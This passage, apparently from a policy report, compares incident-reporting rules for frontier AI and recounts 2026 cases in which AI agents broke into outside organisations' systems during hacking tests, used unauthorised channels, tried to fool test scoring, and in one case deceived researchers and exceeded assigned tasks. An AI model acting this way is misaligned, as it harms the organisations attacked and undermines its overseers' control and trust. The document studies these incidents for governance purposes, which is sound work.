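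The requirement also gave fewer people access to the safety reports than some of the publicity suggested. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Releases New Pentagon Data on Military Aviation Accidents* (2025) promoted it as a way to "force release" of the root causes of accidents, and Warren wrote in her letter that it would inform the public as well as Congress. But Defense One names the Senate Armed Services Committee as the recipient. Its members could presumably read the summaries, while families, other members of Congress and the public would have no automatic right to see them.

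It is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered the summaries or whether the committee took any action after the deadline. Neither appears to have announced a delivery. Two House subcommittees heard GAO's testimony on the Osprey in February 2026, before the summaries were due. If the summaries did arrive, senators could compare the safety boards' findings with what the services did about them, a check the Osprey program lacked for more than a decade.

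## What must AI developers report about dangerous test results today?

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to report every dangerous test result. In three American states, a result that harms nobody counts as a reportable incident only if the model deceived its developer in particular circumstances. But the same laws require large developers to summarise some of their risk assessments for officials or the public, so a result that isn't an incident may still appear in those summaries.

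### The definition that three states share

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains its final wording. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in almost identical words as any of the following:

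- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), if it causes death or injury
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if it does so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

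A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

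Only the deception clause can apply when there are no victims. Suppose that during ordinary training an agent edits its activity log to hide from engineers that it looked up the answers to a coding exercise. The developer would have to report this if it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, but cheating on a coding exercise might not demonstrate that. If the engineers had designed the exercise to test whether the agent would edit the log, the result would be exempt, however alarming it was.

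The exemption is reasonable because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and often, and an agency that received a report each time would struggle to find the important ones. Without the exemption, a company could also reduce its reports by testing less. But tests designed to elicit deception are the most likely to find it early, so the exemption may keep some of the best warnings from officials.

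These laws do not count hazardous capabilities as incidents. A test result showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon does not qualify, because the model has deceived nobody and no harm has occurred.

The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used a wider definition. It covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including harm from autonomous behaviour or failed safeguards, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. A worrying test result could have met that standard. The governor signed the narrower version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state office that administers the act may still add reporting requirements by regulation.

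### Test results that come out in other ways

All three states require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. The finding about biological weapons should therefore appear in the summary in some form. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must generally explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

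Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois officials must agree to it.

Under these duties, a company that finds a dangerous capability but neither releases the model nor uses it internally might not have to tell anyone, even though other developers training similar models might badly need that result. Three months is also a long time to wait for a warning.

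### What happens to a report in the three states

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

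The ordinary report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause.

In Illinois, developers report to the state's emergency agency and to the attorney general, who can sue them. In New York, they report to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing the reports to the attorney general. In California, they report to the Office of Emergency Services, but the state's attorney general may also forward the reports to other parts of government, which implies the attorney general can obtain them.

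All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. The California Legislature justified this by saying that disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Unlike the military's privilege, the exemption is meant to protect the public from dangerous information, and it contains no promise to the person who supplies it.

The exemption stops a journalist from requesting the report, but the act does not stop the attorney general from using it as evidence against the developer. It also does not expressly prevent a judge from ordering the developer to give its copy to an injured plaintiff. Like New York's act, it leaves existing legal rights and remedies in place.

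Penalties reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, which matches the final act on incident reporting, set the same amounts as New York, according to the Illinois General Assembly. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these penalties apply only to large ones. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

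Each state will also publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. These summaries could have the same weakness as a sanitised military report. There are so few frontier AI developers that readers may guess which one a summary describes, and officials trying to prevent this may leave out most of what other developers could learn from.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach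 of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A dangerous test result that stays in the laboratory causes none of these, so it falls outside the definition.

A code of practice fills in the details of the Act's requirements. Developers may follow it or show in some other way that they comply with the Act, which the Commission could enforce against them from August 2026 (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The reporting deadlines in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. A developer might therefore have to report an escape before anyone can show further damage. Developers who follow the code also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and evaluations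 before releasing it, so officials should learn about many dangerous capabilities.

The duty to report is less clear when a model misbehaves before release. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing on models not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer might argue that this exclusion covers an agent that escapes from an internal test.

The code requires much more detail about incidents than the American laws do. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, developers must describe the chain of events and the root cause. They must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. This resembles the work of a Safety Investigation Board, except that the company investigates itself and sends its analysis to a regulator that can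 fine it.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, it gives much less protection than a use restriction. The AI Office could agree that a company had admitted nothing and still use the facts in its report to decide what to investigate.

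The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. The EU has deferred its main requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious harm, or some deception of the developer | Same | Same | Serious harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
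| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office and national authorities |
| Kept confidential | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Same | Same, plus full audit reports | Trade secrets and other confidential information |
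| Published | Risk summaries at release; yearly incident summary from 2027 | Same, with the incident summary from 2028 | Same, with the incident summary from 2029; redacted audits | Summaries of model reports, if needed to reduce risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Ban on using the report against the developer | No | No | No | No, though reporting is not an admission |

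Many other countries have less in place. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to the House's official record. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

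The bill's definition of an incident is in some ways wider than the states'. A company would have to report a system that resisted a lawful shutdown, or that hid "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring mechanism, even if this did no harm. The same applies to a loss of control, which includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. The company would have to report other unintended conduct only if the conduct killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million in economic damage.

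But Lieu's text of 13 July limits all of these to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. The bill's exclusion is broader than that of the state laws, which exempt only tests designed to elicit deception. If an agent unexpectedly deceived its developer during a test of its coding skills, the states might require a report, but the bill would not.

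The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" but leaves "other structured testing" undefined. So if an agent escaped its test environment, the developer could argue that the test was still going on, and the government could reply that the environment was no longer controlled.

The next table applies these definitions to four invented cases. Regulators or judges might read the texts differently.

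| Result | Incident in the three states? | Serious incident in the EU? | Incident under the federal bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test shows that an unreleased model could help make a biological weapon | No | No | No |
| An agent hides its actions in a test designed to provoke this | No | No | No |
| An agent hides its actions during ordinary training | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not | Probably, unless training counts as structured testing |
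| An agent escapes a security test and does $5 million of damage to another company | Probably not, unless it also deceived its developer | Possibly, but the exclusion for testing may apply | Unclear |

The bill would exempt the information companies submit from public records laws. However, the department receiving the reports could also subpoena documents, order a shutdown and fine a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Companies would have a modest incentive to disclose violations voluntarily, because the department would have to consider whether they had done so when setting a fine.

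Congress could also weaken the state laws. In June 2026, two House members released a draft bill that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks but would stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026).

### Sharing results voluntarily

Developers can tell each other about results they don't have to report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement the forum's member companies signed in March 2025. The forum is an industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information.

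The agreement covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm, including through weapons, cyberattacks or model autonomy

The finding about biological weapons, which no law treats as an incident, fits the last category well. Misaligned behaviour fits it less clearly. An agent that hides its actions might count as showing a concerning degree of autonomy, but a company that did not want to disclose the behaviour could decide otherwise.

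Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. This restriction closely resembles the military's, but it rests on an agreement between companies and would not by itself bind a court or regulator. The forum reports that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year, but gives no examples or figures.

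The forum also argues that people confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is a continuing exchange meant to prevent harm, incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a defined event, and incident response means containing the damage and recovering. After the hypothetical crash, warning other bases about skipped inspections would be sharing, notifying headquarters would be reporting, and putting out the fire would be response.

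The forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report, and that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports. Its members have an obvious interest in narrow reporting duties, but both warnings are plausible. Still, Denmark's aviation reform suggests that mandatory reporting need not make people less candid if it comes with protection for those who report.

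Some developers have also promised to tell governments about certain test results. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had committed to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model reached a capability level that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no similar commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

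### How close these rules come to a two-track regime

The state laws already let developers file reports in confidence and require officials to publish anonymised summaries, much as an air force circulates sanitised reports. But they do not restrict what the reports can be used for. An attorney general could use a developer's incident report to sue it as part of his ordinary duties, while an Air Force commander would commit an offence if he used the mechanic's confidential statement to punish him.

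The laws also treat the company as the source of the information and contain little about the people inside it who know what happened. An engineer who configured a test badly gets no promise that her answers to the company's investigators will be used only for safety. The states protect some employees who report serious dangers or violations, but she may only have made a mistake she would rather not discuss.

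Nobody outside the company has to find out why an incident happened, either. Illinois comes closest, because from 2028 it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit. The auditor checks whether the company met the act's requirements, which include following its own published safety rules, but does not have to investigate particular incidents. If an AI agent damaged a business's servers, the business would therefore have no equivalent of the Accident Investigation Board's report. It could read an anonymised summary a year or more later, or sue the developer and try to obtain the evidence itself.

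## How were dangerous AI test results disclosed in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Neither company had a protection like the military's safety privilege, and no law clearly required the disclosures. They therefore give some idea of what companies will reveal and omit without such a privilege.

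### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems. It could tell that the intruder was an AI agent, but its notice, which Willison quotes, described the model behind it as "still not known". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI took another three days to work out that the agents were its own.

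By then, OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of trouble. The dates in the table come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking test in which agents are using a message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
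| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared software service, and shut it down |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells the service's developer, JFrog, about a flaw in the software |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies compare evidence |
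| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and outside researchers publish theirs |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly about a day after it found the link, sooner than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow for the incidents their laws cover. But it had little chance of keeping the incident secret, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

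OpenAI disclosed the activity in stages. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This first announcement didn't mention the May sighting or the June alert. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. It first described the message board publicly at a security conference on 5 August, and the report three weeks later included the early sightings by its staff.

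### What happened to the early warnings

At least two groups of OpenAI employees knew about a message board before the July outage, but the leaders who handled the outage did not, and hacking tests resumed two days later. This looks more like the FAA's failure to act on its controllers' warnings than the mechanic's silence, because people noticed the problem and at least some looked into it.

OpenAI told JFrog about a software flaw the day after it investigated the outage, as security teams routinely do, but it seems to have had no equally reliable way to tell its own leaders that agents were misbehaving.

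In the summary it published with the technical report, OpenAI conceded that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. It wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report uses "could have" in an otherwise almost identical sentence. OpenAI has not explained the difference, but "should" comes closer to admitting fault, which a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to avoid.

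OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a test. After the most severe automated alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this might have stopped the June test if the alert had counted as that severe.

OpenAI has said much less about why its employees acted as they did. The May team may have thought the message board was a curiosity, or may have told a manager who did nothing. The on-call staff may have worried about delaying other people's work. OpenAI's technical report concentrates on technical lessons and leaves the handling of such incidents to a separate review. Like the mechanic, whoever advised against stopping the test in June knows the reasons for a decision that now looks bad.

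### The outside researchers

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine how its agents had behaved. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers describe spending six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

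OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, which excluded the May sighting, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The researchers could therefore examine what the agents did, but not why OpenAI failed to stop them sooner. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the researchers' access. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

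METR's researchers also knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. But investigators who need an invitation have to consider whether they will get another, a pressure the NTSB avoids because it does not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash.

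Some of the most detailed public evidence came from the victim, Hugging Face, which published a report in late July. The report ran to 23 pages, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI contributed to it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's later report notably less technical. It contained no computer code and left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. It also referred to one affected company only as "Organization 1", much as an air force would sanitise a report.

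### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500.

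On 27 July, Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. Anthropic published its account three days later. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic initially reached had noticed anything. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could probably have kept its incidents secret for some time, perhaps permanently.

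In August, while gathering records for an independent investigation that METR had not yet begun, Anthropic found test runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

This sequence is good evidence that disclosure can lead to further discoveries, though it involves only two companies. A private warning from OpenAI through the Frontier Model Forum might have had the same effect, but a public announcement also reaches developers outside the forum, companies that build tests, and potential victims. All four Anthropic incidents happened in tests from the same supplier, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described the problem as one of the evaluation supply chain. Other customers of that supplier would have had good reason to check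 their own records.

The published details were also useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests of the company's models in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. In it, Anthropic thanks OpenAI for making the details public. Anthropic could not have built those tests from a one-line notice that an incident had occurred.

OpenAI and Anthropic both got part of the explanation wrong at first. OpenAI wrote in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, because its models had apparently believed that they were in a simulation. It later decided that the models had disregarded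 considerable evidence that they were not, and had acted recklessly. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims, and attributed them partly to its wish to disclose quickly.

These corrections support the Air Force's practice of releasing facts before conclusions. Anthropic could have told the victims and the public what happened before explaining why. But because it published its first explanation, readers could see that the second was less favourable to the company.

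### A shelved model and a restricted discovery

In September, OpenAI withheld a model because of a dangerous test result. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, the model failed to follow instructions during testing, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

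As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the model harmed nobody, so the case resembles a near miss. OpenAI shelved the model, as a regulator would presumably want, but this also meant it did not have to publish the risk summary that state laws require at release. Other developers could learn from the news reports that the model had been deceptive, but they would need far more detail to look for the same fault in their own models.

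OpenAI had been quicker to volunteer a different kind of result. On 7 August it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also announced more safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Companies may find it easier to announce a dangerous capability than deceptive behaviour, because a capability also shows customers and investors how powerful the model is, but two examples from one company are too few to establish this.

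In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, did not publish their methods, and described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public.

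The case for secrecy here is strong, because a full description could help attackers before everyone has moved to safer systems. Both companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. This secrecy is closer to military classification than to the safety privilege, because it is meant to keep a dangerous method from adversaries, not to encourage witnesses to speak.

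Partial disclosure also caused problems. The National Security Agency, which protects sensitive US government communications, had issued a warning on 2 December that drew on the discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the companies and the government tried to calm people. The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they told the government.

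### The consequences for the companies

Anthropic paused hacking tests. OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. The pauses were costly, but both companies chose them and could decide when to end them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have less control over the European Commission's planned investigations. The Commission's requests for information covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies. The Commission may not have the power to punish either company. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers this kind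 of testing.

The planned investigations cover Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. The first two of those three that Anthropic got in touch with learned of the break-ins from the company, and the Commission probably learned of all three from Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic may therefore face an investigation, and possibly a fine, partly because it searched its records and published what it found. A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to search the company's own records.

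In the United States, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act named the Hugging Face incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, although the bill's exemption for testing could exclude it. They had drafted the bill before Hugging Face announced the incident, which may explain the mismatch. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by major developers' agents. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

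### What would a privilege have added?

A privilege like the military's would not have protected either company from scrutiny, because it would not have covered the break-ins themselves, which were enough to interest the Commission. To remove that risk, a law would have to offer something closer to Denmark's immunity for people who report promptly. Such immunity would be much harder to justify when an outside organisation has been harmed.

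A privilege would also have done little for the other two results. OpenAI could already withhold most of its findings about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the cryptographic weaknesses needed protection from attackers, which a privilege in court would not have provided.

Privileged safety reporting might have helped most with the questions that OpenAI has not answered publicly. Investigators could have promised the May team and the June on-call staff that their statements would be used only for safety, then asked why nobody stopped the tests. The promise might have added nothing, since there is no evidence that these employees were afraid to talk. But they had an obvious reason to be cautious, because lawyers were involved and the whole industry was watching.

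A company can offer part of this protection itself by promising not to discipline employees for what they tell investigators. Anthropic wrote in July that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", and its agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information. That permission is useful, but it is not a promise that the company won't use employees' answers against them. A promise by Anthropic also couldn't stop a court or regulator from asking for a record of the interviews.

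A privilege might also have made the companies more willing to share unfinished analysis with each other, including explanations that later turned out to be wrong. But it could have given them a legal reason to withhold the kind of detail the Commission has requested, or Anthropic's less flattering second explanation.

The more serious gap in 2026 was in the open track of the two-track regime. OpenAI decided what METR could examine, and Hugging Face had to investigate much of the attack itself. If OpenAI could also have claimed privilege, with no independent legal investigation alongside it, the public might never have learned that staff had seen warning signs in May.

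## What legal protection could a private AI company's safety reports have?

A private company cannot claim the military's safety privilege, because that privilege belongs to the executive branch. If OpenAI wanted to keep its own analysis of the Hugging Face break-in out of court, it would have to rely on two protections that any American business can use. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, although an opponent who shows enough need can overcome it.

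Both protections depend on the document's purpose. A report written to prevent another accident doesn't qualify for either, which gives companies a reason to put lawyers in charge of the investigation.

### Investigations run by lawyers

In September 2017, hackers attacked the law firm Clark Hill, and confidential information about one of its clients, Guo Wengui, became public. Guo sued the firm and asked for a report that the security consultants Duff & Phelps had written about the attack. Clark Hill refused, saying that its outside lawyers had hired the consultants. It claimed to have run two separate investigations, one in which its usual security contractor dealt with the attack and another in which Duff & Phelps only helped the lawyers prepare for litigation.

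In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the law firm Clark Hill to hand over its report on a cyberattack. A document is not work product if the company would have produced something similar without a lawsuit, and Judge James Boasberg thought Clark Hill would very probably have wanted to know how the hackers got in. He found no evidence that the firm's usual cybersecurity contractor had produced findings of its own. Clark Hill had also shared the report with managers, IT staff and the FBI, and it contained pages of advice on improving security. The judge concluded that the firm had wanted cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice, so attorney-client privilege did not apply either.

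Running two investigations, one confidential and one ordinary, can help a company protect the confidential report if both investigations are real. The retailer Target kept one report on a data breach confidential after disclosing the results of a separate, ordinary investigation. Experian, a credit-reporting company, also protected its report, partly because its incident response team never received the full version. A company therefore strengthens its legal position by keeping the report from the people who would use it to fix the problem. The Air Force does the reverse when it shares privileged findings with a contractor, letting the engineers read them but not the general counsel's office.

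Lawyers became more cautious after a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One. Capital One had hired its investigators through a law firm, but an existing contract called for the same kind of report, and the bank had given copies to many employees, auditors and regulators, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who respond to cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations, because a client that carried out only some of them would look negligent after the next attack. Lawyers also routinely refused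 to give documents to insurers, regulators or police, for fear that sharing them would forfeit legal privilege.

Interviews cannot establish how common these practices are. Schwarcz and colleagues also suspect that some lawyers exaggerate the risk of litigation because it keeps them in charge. Still, an AI developer that followed the same advice could finish an investigation with no written record to share with other developers, or with its own staff a year later.

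Ordinary test results would be even harder to protect. Developers test every new model as part of their business, so a court would probably find that the results would have existed without any lawsuit.

### NASA's reporting system

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026). That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines. An AI developer that finds a dangerous behaviour in its laboratory may similarly have no system for telling other developers.

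The FAA set up a reporting programme in response but asked NASA to run it, because it recognised that people would not trust a system run by the agency that enforces the rules (AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA a report. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA can use to ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy (FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021). Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA does not ask for identities, and it bans the use of reports, or anything derived from them, to punish people. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached confidentiality.

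The receipt is useful if the FAA learns about a violation another way. The agency can still record the violation, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence if they reported within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately, and have no other violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached.

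Suppose the mechanic worked for an airline, and a colleague spotted the leaking hydraulic line before take-off. He could tell NASA about the skipped inspection, and the FAA could not use his report against him. But he skipped it deliberately, so he could still lose his licence if the FAA found the gap in the maintenance log. If the aircraft had crashed, NASA would have sent his report and his name to the NTSB and the FAA. The civilian system protects him after a near miss but not after an accident, roughly the opposite of the Air Force's promise of confidentiality.

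NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received over 2.3 million reports in 50 years and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Mechanics sent only about 3% of the reports received in February 2026, so even a trusted system may receive few reports from some of the people who know the most.

Without waiting for a law, AI companies could set up an independent custodian by contract to hold their safety reports, as NASA does for aviation. But a private custodian could not waive anyone's penalties, and a court could order it to hand over whatever it had kept.

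### Safety data that airlines volunteer

NASA's system mainly serves individuals. A company that wants to give safety data directly to the FAA can use the FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*, federal rules usually called Part 193. Congress authorised these rules in the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, which bars the FAA from disclosing such information if the agency finds, among other things, that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering it and that secrecy is consistent with the agency's safety duties.

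The FAA then refuses public records requests for the information. If it receives a subpoena, it consults the company and releases the material only if both agree or a court orders it. In an urgent case, a company can apply orally and get protection for 60 days. A similar rule for AI could cover a dangerous test result that other developers needed to know about within the week.

The FAA may still disclose the information to correct a continuing hazard or to help a criminal investigation. Part 193 does not limit the FAA's power to punish the company, which is left to other policies. It covers only what the FAA receives through the programme, so it does not protect the airline's own copy.

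In 2006, a jet operated by Comair, a regional airline, took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. Plaintiffs asked for reports that Comair's employees had filed under the Aviation Safety Action Program, a reporting scheme for airline staff that the FAA's *Order 8000.82* (2003) had brought under Part 193. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) reports that the court, in line with two earlier decisions, held that the rules restricted the FAA but gave the airline no privilege. The plaintiffs could have the reports on confidential terms.

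Claims Journal (2008) reported that the judge said Congress or the FAA would have to change the rules to keep such reports out of lawsuits. A pilots' union leader warned that the ruling could destroy the programme nationwide. That warning seems to have been too pessimistic, since Wei and Heim found that the FAA still runs at least eight voluntary programmes for aviation workers. Employees may care more about their jobs and licences than about whether someone sues the airline.

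### Hospitals and the Patient Safety Act

Congress gave hospitals the kind of privilege that Comair lacked. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can report medical errors to a patient safety organisation, a separate body that analyses them and cannot be a regulator or health insurer. With limited exceptions, nobody can use a subpoena or pretrial discovery to obtain information that the hospital assembled for this purpose and reported. The privilege doesn't cover medical records, billing information or other original documents, so an injured patient can still use those in a lawsuit. This is probably the American law for private bodies that most resembles the military's safety privilege.

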